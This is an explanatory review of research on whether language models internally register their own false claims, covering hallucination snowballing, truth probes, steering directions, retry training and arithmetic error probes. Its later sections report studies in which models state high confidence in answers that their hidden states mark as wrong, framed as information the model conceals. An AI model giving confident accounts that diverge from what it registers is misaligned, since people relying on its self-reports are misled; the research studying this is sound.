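# Internal signs that a language model registers its earlier answer as false while continuing it

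## What the claim is and how it is tested

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from all the text before it, including its own. A false statement early in an answer therefore becomes input for the rest. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said it is not. Such cases raise the question of whether anything inside the model marks the claim as false while the model continues the answer. Some experiments find such a mark, while in others the internal measurement shifts to agree with what the model has written.

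Zhang and colleagues used the term snowballing for a model making further false statements to stay consistent with an earlier false claim. To measure it, they wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions in which a wrong answer needs a checkable falsehood to support it. One set asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. All of the numbers are, so a model that answers "no" has to justify it with a false factorisation. Another asks whether a US senator from a given state ever attended a given college. None did, so a model that answers "yes" has to name someone falsely. The last lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a particular route exists, which it never does. GPT-4 opened its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40% of the time, so both usually committed to an answer before explaining it. But for large enough inputs, and assuming some standard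 conjectures in complexity theory, the prime and flight questions need more sequential steps than a model of this design can carry out before producing a single token.

The researchers then extracted the false claim from each explanation and presented it to the same model in a new session. The conference version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), added Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat and a rerun on newer versions of the two OpenAI models.

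| Model | Wrong answers | False supporting claims rejected when asked separately |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), spring 2023 | 60.1% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 83.4% | 87.0% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 66.7% | 93.7% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 75.9% | 93.4% |

These are averages over the three sets, and the results vary widely between sets. In 2023 ChatGPT rejected its invented flights in 396 of 410 cases but its false factorisations in only 125 of 339. One cell is also misprinted. It gives 98 of 153 senator claims as 68.6% instead of 64.1%, and correcting it would lower ChatGPT's average to about 66%.

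The reply that counted as recognition was always "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" on such checks would look more knowledgeable than it is. The claim GPT-4 rejected was also the factorisation, which came after its opening "no", and a model can see that 13 does not divide 9677 without knowing that 9677 is prime. The experiment therefore shows that the false support was avoidable, but it provides much less evidence about whether GPT-4 could have seen that its opening "no" was wrong.

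Asking the models to think step by step cut the error rate to 3.9% for GPT-4 and 9.4% for ChatGPT. But on composite questions, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime, both models got more than half wrong even with that prompt, and over 65% of those errors snowballed.

Those models are all old now, but *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides more recent evidence that errors lead to more errors. It checked long factual answers claim by claim. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one at 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely at 8 billion. Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in bigger models, but this describes only the ratio. The rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 0.74 to 0.29 as the models grew, which implies that the rate after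 an unsupported one also fell, from roughly 0.80 to 0.50.

### Three meanings of "the model knows it is wrong"

The claim that GPT-4 "knew" 13 was not a factor can refer to at least three different measurements, which often give conflicting results.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) separates three measurements: stored knowledge, momentary belief and retraction. Stored knowledge is the answer the model gives when asked about a fact separately, without its earlier claim in context. Momentary belief is the reading of a truth probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal state, just after the model gives its answer. ("Belief" is only a label for this score here; whether the label is accurate is a later question.) Retraction is the model's unprompted statement that the answer it has just given is wrong. For example, a model asked to name a politician born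 in New York City might answer Hillary Clinton, then contradict itself when asked separately where she was born. Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that conflicted with the model's correct stored knowledge, and examined momentary belief and retraction in those cases.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures stored knowledge by degree. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculates the share of pairs in which a score drawn from the model ranks the correct answer higher. One question asks who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Two correct answers ("Volvo", "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the probability that Google's Gemma 2 9B would generate them got three pairs right. Asking the model to judge each answer got five right, and a probe on its internal state got all eight. Across three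 models and four kinds of fact, the probe always beat the best score based on output probabilities, by 40% on average but by only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries.

A model can even give substantial probability to the correct answer at the moment it makes an error. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probability that a model gives to all first tokens that could begin the correct answer. This sum was at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of wrong answers from instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, and the share rose with model size. These figures may overstate how often a model suppresses knowledge, because about four fifths of these cases began with a token that fits the correct answer and then went wrong. For example, when the answer is Adam Smith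 and the model writes Adam Levine, the probability on "Adam" may have reflected Levine rather than Smith. Cases where the first token itself was wrong make up between 2.9% and 10.2% of all wrong answers.

These results concern how a wrong answer comes about. The gap between what a model registers and what it goes on to write is narrower, and a case needs four things to count as one:

1. The earlier claim is false.
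2. It stands in the context as the model's own output.
3. An internal reading marks it as false.
4. The later text relies on it.

Without the second condition, the false claim could be a user's premise, as in "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?". Without the third, the model may lack the fact, and without the fourth, there is one error with nothing built on it. The 9677 experiment meets the first, second and fourth conditions, but its only evidence for the third is a separate conversation, because OpenAI does not expose its models' internal states. It can also be unclear whether the second condition is met, because experimenters often write the false claim themselves and place it in the assistant's turn, a technique called prefill. The model continues such text as its own but might never have written it, so an internal reading may reflect the oddness of the text and have little to do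 with its falsity.

### Hidden states and probes

The model processes its input in a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed here. At each token it keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and every layer adds its result to that vector. The vector at a given token after a given layer is called a hidden state, or an activation of the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Because a hidden state depends only on its own token and those before it, the state at the end of a question cannot contain information about which answer the model will happen to sample.

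In the long answers Chakrabarti studied, the model's uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first fabrication and halved within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger reference model took three to five tokens to halve. He describes the remaining danger as invisible to the model itself. But his argument covers only detectors that use next-token probabilities. Hidden states hold more information than those probabilities, and the argument leaves open what a detector could find there.

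The usual instrument for looking there is a linear probe. Researchers collect hidden states h from many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a weight for every number in the vector:

p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight in w and adds up the results, and b is a constant. When w · h + b is 0, the probability is 0.5; at 2 it is 0.88, and at −2 it is 0.12. Fitting chooses w and b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and it does not change the model. The probe is deliberately simple because a large classifier could use the material in the hidden state to compute whether an answer is right, and its success would then be little evidence about the model. A linear probe can only detect a distinction that the model already represents along a straight line.

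A second method needs no fitting. It subtracts the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones to get a truth direction: w = μ_true − μ_false. To score a new state h, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, subtract the midpoint μ between the two averages and measure how far the remainder lies along the direction: (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖. For example, suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands, and true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). The direction would be (2, 0) and the midpoint (2, 1). A new state at (2.5, 4) would score 0.5, on the true side, and its second number would not affect the score because the direction's second number is zero.

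The earliest studies date from 2022 and 2023. Burns and colleagues searched hidden states for knowledge of truth without using labels, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell true statements from false, and Marks and Tegmark studied the geometry that separates the two. In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed that a single "truthfulness hyperplane" serves many datasets. Yang and Jia point out that much of this success came on true and false statements written for the purpose, which may not resemble the errors a model makes in its own writing. Levinstein and Herrmann had already found in 2023 that such probes often fail on unfamiliar material.

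A probe that works shows a correlation. The information is present in the hidden state, but the model may make no use of it. To find out, researchers intervene. Steering adds a direction v to the hidden state, or subtracts it, while the model is writing:

h′ = h ± αv

where α sets the strength. Yang and Jia did this only at the last token of an answer, with a truth direction from separate trivia data, and let the model continue undisturbed. If the later text changes in the way the direction predicts, the direction has a causal role. Any strong enough push can derail a model, so a push of equal length in a random direction makes a useful comparison.

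Activation patching replaces a model's hidden state with a real one from another run, rather than altering it artificially. For the prime example, one could give an open model the question GPT-4 was asked and run it twice, with "Yes" as the first word of the answer in one run and "No" in the other. One would then copy the hidden state at that word, in one layer, from the "Yes" run into the "No" run and let the "No" run continue. If the model stops offering factors, the commitment to "not prime" passes through that state. Repeating the swap at other layers and tokens shows where the difference between the runs affects the continuation.

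### Scoring a probe

Most studies report a probe's success as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one. For example, if a probe scores three wrong answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three right ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the wrong answer has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs. The exception is the pair 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the probe tends to give right answers higher error scores than wrong ones.

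AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, which matters a great deal in practice. If 10 of 1,000 steps are wrong, a detector that flags 80% of wrong steps and 10% of right ones raises 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

The score also depends on the labels. Some probes learn to classify statements as true or false, usually from trivia that the tested model did not write. When such a probe classifies a model's wrong answer as true, either the model's internal state represents the answer as true or the probe has failed to generalize to new material. Distinguishing these requires further evidence, such as whether the probe's output predicts what the model does next.

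Other probes predict whether a chain of reasoning will end in the right result. They can do well without detecting any error, by picking up how hard the question is, because models fail more often on hard questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted whether the answer would be correct from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. A probe that detects errors has to improve on that prediction. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for probes at both points. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a probe at the end of the question reached an AUROC of 0.76, and a probe on the words of the answer reached 0.85. On mathematics, the scores were 0.72 and 0.92. By this measure, much of the signal on trivia was present before the model answered, while on mathematics the answer added far more.

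A probe may also learn to predict whether the model will later call its answer wrong. A high AUROC then means that the probe can predict this verdict before the model states it. The AUROC would be just as high for a model that called its correct answers wrong.

Even when the label is "right or wrong answer", the choice of examples can change what the probe learns. Gekhman and colleagues note that right answers come mostly from questions the model knows and wrong ones from questions it does not, so a probe may learn to detect familiar questions. If researchers write the wrong answers themselves, the probe may detect text to which the model assigns low probability. To avoid these problems, Gekhman and colleagues trained on questions the model answers correctly by default, with wrong answers sampled from the same model at high randomness. They did not test how much the other ways of choosing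 examples harm the probe.

### Controls

One test of such a result is to compare the probe with a text-only baseline, a classifier that has no access to the model's hidden states. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fed the question text to a separate OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into vectors, and trained a classifier on its output. On TriviaQA, the dataset used to train both methods, this classifier slightly beat the probe. That result alone would show only that some questions look hard. On new subjects, the probe beat the best baseline by 0.05 to 0.18 AUROC for the countries of cities and by 0.10 to 0.22 for the birth years of notable people. The model's own output probabilities provide a second baseline that is easy to compute.

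Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. Gekhman and colleagues do this by counting pairs. Orgad and colleagues had a probe choose among 30 answers the model had given to the same question. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, especially those where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. A probe that only detected hard questions could not have produced that gain.

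Probes fail most often when they are tested on new data. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scores were above 0.5, partly because the researchers counted a reversed ranking as a success. After they subtracted the score achieved using output probabilities alone, little improvement remained except between tasks that require similar skills. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found using trivia questions also failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, regardless of how much training data they used. A direction's meaning may also change within a single conversation, which tests on isolated questions cannot reveal.

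## Mistakes marked at the step where they are made

Multi-step problems are useful for studying internal signs of error because a program can check each step and find exactly where a solution goes wrong. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used them to study why models don't correct a mistake as soon as they make it, even though they can often find it in the finished solution when asked. They trained small models from scratch on correct solutions only, so the training text contained no errors or corrections for the models to copy.

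### The can_next probe

The models use a modified GPT-2 design with 12 layers and are trained only on maths problems written by a program. Each problem defines some quantities in terms of others. In one, a dance studio has 17 school daypacks, a film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of the two. The quantities form a dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every other one that depends on it. A quantity can be computed only when every quantity with an arrow to it has a value. To keep the arithmetic easy, all results are remainders after division by 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7.

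Each sentence of a solution first names a quantity and then computes it. The model typically makes its mistake when it names the quantity. For example, opening a solution with "Define Central High's Film Studio as" commits the model to computing a sum before either number is available. It cannot delete those words, so any value it writes next has no basis.

The can_next probe reads the last layer's hidden state just after the words "Define A as", where A stands for any quantity, and predicts whether the model can compute A next. It evaluates a single step, unlike probes that score a whole chain of reasoning. Over all the quantities in a problem, the probe was right 99% of the time, even for problems with 32 operations, although the models had trained on problems with at most 21. But at the first wrong sentence in the models' own solutions, it classified the quantity as not ready to be computed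 in only about 60% of cases.

A coin toss would flag half of these errors, but also half of the correct steps. The probe's overall accuracy is too high for it to raise many such false alarms, unless ready quantities are very rare among those tested, so a flag is informative. In the other 40% of errors, the probe classified the quantity as ready, in agreement with what the model had written. This is probably because a model is most likely to name the wrong quantity when its hidden states misrepresent which values it already has, and a probe that reads those states will then be wrong as well.

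The probe also slightly changes the model it reads. Besides a linear classifier on the last layer, the researchers trained a rank-8 change to the table that turns input tokens into vectors, which means it can shift those vectors along only eight independent directions. All the other weights stayed fixed. Ye and colleagues take the success of such a small adaptation as a sign that the model "already knows" it has made a mistake. But fitting it took between a quarter and a half as much text as the model's entire training. A second version partly reduces this concern, because it also reached 99% with only 0.25% as much text, though it adjusted more parameters.

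Ye and colleagues suggest that the signal appears only after the name because the name narrows the model's task. Before the name, the model has to choose among all the quantities in the problem, and it may wrongly treat one of them as ready to compute. After the name, it only has to compute that one quantity. Its attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier tokens, can then search for the specific inputs, and their absence affects the hidden state. The researchers did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, part of the delay is unavoidable, because the mistakenly chosen name is also what directs the model's attention to the missing inputs.

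### Detecting an error and correcting it

Ye and colleagues then used the probe in a procedure they call "retry upon regret". The probe checks each sentence, and if it flags an error, the model goes back to the end of the previous sentence and samples again, up to ten times per solution. On problems with 23 operations, this raised the share of fully correct solutions from 78% to 80%. Beam search, which develops several partial solutions in parallel and keeps the most probable, brought no noticeable improvement even with 32 partial solutions.

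A perfect detector, which the researchers could build because a program has access to the dependency graph, improved accuracy much more. A made-up example shows how a good probe can help so little. Suppose that at one hard step the model names an unready quantity in 90% of attempts, and the probe misses 40% of those errors. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of being right, a 36% chance of passing with an error and a 54% chance of leading to a retry. With enough retries, errors that the probe misses make up 36 of every 46 accepted steps, and only the other 10, or 22%, are right. With a perfect detector, ten retries would raise the chance of a right step to 69%.

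Training on mistakes gave a far larger gain. Ye and colleagues created what they call retry data by inserting mistakes into the solutions. Each mistake names a quantity that can't be computed yet, and is followed by a special token that means "go back" and then the correct step. The table shows results on 23-operation problems for models trained on problems with at most 15 operations.

| Training and procedure | Fully correct solutions |
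|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 78% |
| Correct solutions only, with retry upon regret | 80% |
| Correct solutions, then low-rank finetuning on retry data | 63–79% |
| Correct solutions, then finetuning of all weights on retry data | 88% |
| Retry data from the start, error rate 20% | 88–92% |
| Retry data from the start, error rate 50% | 94–95% |

The models trained from the start on retry data saw the same amount of text as the original model, so they saw fewer problems. They did not learn to make more mistakes. At an error rate of 20%, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because the correct step was still the most likely continuation in the training text. The researchers also created artificial mistakes by taking a quantity from a later sentence, naming it early and then withdrawing it, although it could sometimes already be computed. At a rate of 20%, these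 mistakes raised accuracy to 91%, but at 50% accuracy fell to 61%.

The main result is that a rank-8 change was enough for the model to detect errors, but low-rank finetuning did not teach it to correct them, even at rank 256 with plenty of data. Ye and colleagues suspect that correcting an error is harder than detecting it because the model must revise its internal computation and find another route.

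These are tiny models in an artificial world, and a later attempt to apply the idea to ordinary models, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, had little success. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) finetuned three existing models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. Accuracy on multiplication hardly changed. On Sudoku it rose by roughly 10% for two of the models and not at all for the third.

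To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and let the finetuned model continue. In Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of inserted errors, but only 8% of the real errors that the same base model made when finetuned on clean solutions. For Gemma on multiplication, recognition fell from 83% of inserted errors to 20% of real ones. The kind of error does not explain the gap in multiplication, because the inserted errors reproduced over 95% of the real ones digit for digit. The difference was where they occurred. A real error occurs where the model's own processing has gone wrong, while an inserted one can fall on a step the model would have got right. The can_next probe's drop from 99% to 60% fits the same explanation. Even when Qwen recognised a real error, it did not always correct it. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of real errors and corrected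 40%.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), a more recent study, concludes that models fail to correct themselves mainly because they do not monitor their own reasoning. It examined four open models that expressed their confidence as percentages in the text, and found that they turned away from wrong paths when the researchers inserted expressions of uncertainty. But the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was, so correction is also a large part of the difficulty. The study measures monitoring by the confidence a model writes down, and a hidden state could contain an error signal that never reaches those percentages.

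Larger models often need only a small cue to correct themselves. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.57 on a test of self-correction. Appending the word "Wait" to its text raised this to 0.90, almost the same as the 0.91 of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The same addition raised the score of Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, from 0.05 to 0.79. The study attributes the advantage of reasoning models partly to training on sequences of errors and corrections. Unlike the models of Ye and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 evidently already had much of the ability to correct itself but needed something to trigger it.

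### An error direction in a reasoning model

One researcher looked for that trigger in an informal weekend project on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning on problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The researcher cut each text at a natural break about halfway through and made a copy with the last number changed. This usually turned a correct step into a wrong one. The process produced about 49,000 pairs of clean and corrupted texts.

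For each pair, the researcher compared the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Actually" as the next word. The researcher kept only the pairs in which the corrupted version raised these scores by more than 3 on average, which left about 21,000. An increase of 3 multiplies a word's odds by about 20 relative to a word whose score stays the same. The filter removed changes that made no real difference to the text, but it also removed every error to which the model showed little reaction, so the remaining pairs are cases in which a correction was already likely.

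The researcher used activation patching to find where the reaction arises. Copying the corrupted run's hidden state into the clean run at layer 20 reproduced most of the difference in scores, and later layers added smaller refinements. The researcher then subtracted the average clean state at that layer from the average corrupted one to get a single direction. Copying only the part of the hidden state along this direction still reproduced most of the effect.

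The next experiment held that part at a fixed value while the model wrote. At the value typical of corrupted texts, the model began to correct reasoning that contained no mistake, and at the value typical of clean texts, it ignored mistakes that were present. This also worked outside mathematics. When the value was held low, the model accepted a statement that the capital of France is Tokyo. Like Yang and Jia's steering towards retraction, this is causal evidence.

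The signal also appeared early. In one example that the researcher traced token by token, the corrupted version already scored higher along the direction at the altered number, well before the model might write "Wait". The signal weakened as the text went on. This could mean that the model tends to catch an error quickly or not at all, although a single trace is weak evidence.

The researcher also searched the model's unaltered reasoning for places where the direction was most active, because inserted errors cannot show how the model processes its own. Many of these places were mistakes followed by a line break and "Wait". But the strongest activation in the samples was on a clear error that the model never corrected. If the direction only prepared the model to write a correction, a correction should have been especially likely there. The researcher concluded that the direction represents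 the error itself, and that later components determine whether a correction follows.

That conclusion rests on one example from one model. The researcher acknowledges that the project did not measure precision (how many activations fall on real errors) or recall (how many errors activate the direction). The link to "Wait" is also in doubt because the direction partly overlaps with the ones that raise the scores of "Wait" and "But" in the output, so adding it makes those words more likely even if it doesn't detect errors. However, the researcher measured this direct effect and found that most of the influence runs through later layers. Holding the direction low also removed the correction altogether. If the direction only made the model prefer one word, the model should have begun its correction with another.

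### Errors, doubt and the word "Wait"

Later work on related models confirms that such directions can cause backtracking, in which a model abandons or rechecks a line of reasoning, but gives less support to the idea that they detect errors. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model distilled into Llama. They took their direction from hidden states 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Adding it at layer 10 made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and increased these words more than the comparison directions did.

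Ward and colleagues also derived a direction from the original Llama model, which was not trained in long reasoning, as it processed the same texts. This direction worked almost as well on the reasoning model, although it did not directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Neither direction made the original Llama backtrack. Training for reasoning apparently connected an existing direction to a new behaviour. It is unclear what the direction represents, and it detects backtracking poorly. It was active across much of the text, sometimes without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. Ward and colleagues believe it is one of several signals that the model combines. Random noise in the hidden states also produced more "Wait", so a rise in such words after an intervention is weak evidence that the intervention affected an error signal.

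The word "wait" also has more than one function. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identified a small set of internal features in the same distilled Llama model that make "wait" more or less likely. Different features led the model to start over, recall earlier knowledge, express uncertainty or double-check a result, and only some of these behaviors imply that something is wrong.

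Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They examined three models of 32 billion parameters, including a larger relative of the one in the weekend project, and marked every sentence in which the model reached an answer and could have stopped. Between 84% and 89% of the texts contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed about five to nine times on average. At least half of the proposals before the last one were immediately followed by a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm". Most of this rechecking left the answer unchanged, so "Wait" is a poor sign that the preceding answer was wrong.

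Cheng and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in each proposed answer from 0 to 9, and took the difference between the average hidden states at high and low ratings as a confidence direction. Pushing the models along this direction towards low confidence at a proposal raised the probability of a backtracking word by 0.36 to 0.42, and pushing them towards high confidence lowered it by 0.22 to 0.34. These effects matched those of a direction fitted to backtracking, but the backtracking direction barely changed the confidence ratings.

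The direction from the weekend project could therefore represent low confidence rather than error. An altered number is both an error and improbable text, and either could lower the model's confidence. A correct but difficult step would help distinguish the two readings, because a confidence direction should be active there and an error direction should not. The weekend project did not make that comparison, and its best example, an uncorrected error, fits both readings. Doubt does not fully explain backtracking, however. The correlation between a model's stated confidence and whether it stopped at an answer was only 0.15 across all texts and 0.22 within a text.

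An inserted error does not always snowball into a wrong final answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, placed a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning. In 55% to 78% of cases on school mathematics problems, three distilled R1 models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 43% of cases on the same problems and 82% on harder ones.

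Phan and colleagues attribute the right answers to a hidden ability to detect errors. They considered whether the models ignore the reasoning and solve the problem again, but the pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question before the final answer. They also extracted a direction from the difference between answers after corrupted reasoning and answers after clean reasoning. The output words it favours include "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B and "Wait" in the largest R1 model. They report that adding this direction helps models find mistakes.

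The pattern almost vanished when the models made the mistakes themselves. Right answers after wrong reasoning made up at most 1.9% of all cases, and wrong reasoning nearly always led to a wrong answer. Phan and colleagues infer that the models do not use the ability without an inserted error. But the comparison is uneven because they inserted errors into problems that the models mostly solve, whereas natural errors occur on problems that the models find hard and may be unable to solve at all. As in the work of Wu and colleagues, success with inserted errors does not reliably predict how models handle their own.

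### Right values behind wrong outputs

The directions so far say at most that something is wrong. Other probes read the correct value itself from the hidden state while the model produces a different one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B additions of two three-digit numbers and read its hidden state at the equals sign. They concentrated on the first digit of the sum, where most of the errors occur. An ordinary linear fit failed, because in this model the digits lie roughly on a circle, with 9 next to 0. So they fitted two sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, which project the hidden state h onto a plane, and converted the angle there into a digit:

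θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h), digit = 10θ / 2π

An angle of 72 degrees, for example, is a fifth of the circle and gives the digit 2. In the deeper layers, this probe predicted the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe, trained on the correct sum instead, exceeded 90%. The model got half of the problems wrong, so even if the second probe made no mistakes on the problems the model got right, it must have found the correct digit in roughly 80% of the model's errors.

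To check that the probe was not doing the addition itself, Sun and colleagues read the two input numbers from an early layer, where they were almost fully available. A probe that could add should have found the sum there too, but the correct sum became readable only in deeper layers. They favor the explanation that the hidden state contains partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probe refines and the model's output stage may fail to decode fully. They do not claim that the model stores the right answer in clean form.

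By comparing the two probes, they could predict whether the model's first digit would be wrong. Most of their detectors were more than 90% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. On additions inside written-out solutions to word problems, accuracy was between 80% and 90%. Having the model redo the flagged steps corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones without making any correct ones wrong. As with retry upon regret, detecting errors worked much better than correcting them.

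This result differs from the can_next probe in two ways. The reading is taken before the model has written its answer, so it predicts an error and cannot be a reaction to one. Also, the researchers' detector compares the two probes, so the hidden state may contain traces of both values without anything in the model marking one as wrong. There is some evidence that small models check sums much more crudely. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) cites a 2025 study of models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which found that they check for errors by matching digits in the text, in parts of the network that act before the higher layers have finished the sum.

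Errors in copying a value from the prompt show a similar gap. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) call these errors procedural hallucinations, meaning that the prompt determines the answer but the model gives a different one. A typical prompt sets one key to "apple", continues with several hundred tokens of filler, sets a second key to "banana", adds more filler and asks for the first key. There are about 50 possible values. When each stretch of filler was 256 tokens long, Qwen2.5-3B was right only 20% of the time, and in 64% of its errors it gave another of the possible values. In those cases, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

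Karim and colleagues describe such a value as "present but not used" and define the gap with mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Here V is the correct value, H the hidden state and Y the value the model chooses. If η is 1, the model's choice uses all the information the hidden state contains about the correct value. If η is low, the hidden state contains information about the correct value that the choice doesn't use. In experiments that swapped hidden states between runs, late attention layers tended to restore the correct value and the processing blocks after them tended to corrupt it, which suggests a cause for low η.

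The 74% is the best result from four settings. With 512 filler tokens it fell to 39%, and on a second task, where one key receives several values and the model must give the first, the probe recovered 35% and 12%. Part of the failure is therefore that the hidden state often does not contain the value in a form the probe can read. Repeating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 with 1,024 filler tokens, which shows that distance was the obstacle. All of these prompts are artificial and contain the answer, so they are weak evidence about facts that a model has to recall. Even when the probe can read "apple", this is not a signal that "banana" is wrong, because the model would also have to register that the two conflict.

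## Predicting from hidden states that a chain of reasoning will fail

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to judge whole chains of reasoning, instead of single steps, in nine open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They concluded that the models detect their own errors while expressing confidence in the result, and that the signal does not help fix them.

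Each model worked through problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, in numbered steps. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the finished solution and fitted a linear probe to predict whether the final answer was wrong. They used 100 problems to fit the probe and choose its layer by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the probe on four fifths of the problems and scoring it on the rest. They then tested five of the models on 200 new problems.

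| Model | Right answers | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | – |
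| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | – |

Most of the paper's further results come from Qwen2.5-3B, which has by far the highest score on new problems. The smallest model's score fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.72 on new problems, so the high cross-validation scores of Phi and the two largest models may be inflated too.

The researchers also asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Wrong solutions averaged 4.55 and right ones 4.87. For Qwen2.5-3B, these ratings separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.674, compared with 0.953 for the probe in the same comparison. Agreement among five sampled solutions, which takes much more compute, reached 0.823. In one example, the model had to work out how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. It correctly found 260 litres a day but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence at 5, while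 the probe gave the solution an error score of 0.932.

Yuan and colleagues place a solution in an "unfaithful region" if the model rates its confidence at 4 or 5 and the probe's error score is above 0.5. This region contains 65% of the wrong solutions. The average confidence rating for wrong solutions is 4.55, so at least three quarters of them received a 4 or 5, and the first condition excludes few. The 65% therefore mainly measures how many wrong solutions the probe flags. The paper does not give the share of right solutions that fall in the region, which would show how often the probe wrongly flags a confident answer.

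The researchers also applied a probe at the end of the first step, which reached an AUROC of 0.787, while a classifier using the words of that step reached 0.590. They interpret the difference of 0.197 as information that the model conceals. However, the probe's score comes from only 89 solutions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.634 to 0.840, while the paper lists 200 for the text classifier. On those 89 solutions, even the probe at the end of the full solution scored only 0.800. The text classifier is also a weak baseline, because it weights words by how often they occur and can't tell a valid equation from an invalid one. Its input was only the first step, whereas the hidden state also depends on the question.

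### Forecasting a failure or recognising an error

A probe could achieve these scores because the hidden state marks a false statement already in the text (recognition) or because it contains information about how likely the model is to fail (a forecast). The third condition for a gap between what a model registers and what it writes requires recognition. A forecast doesn't meet that condition, because the model may not have written anything false yet.

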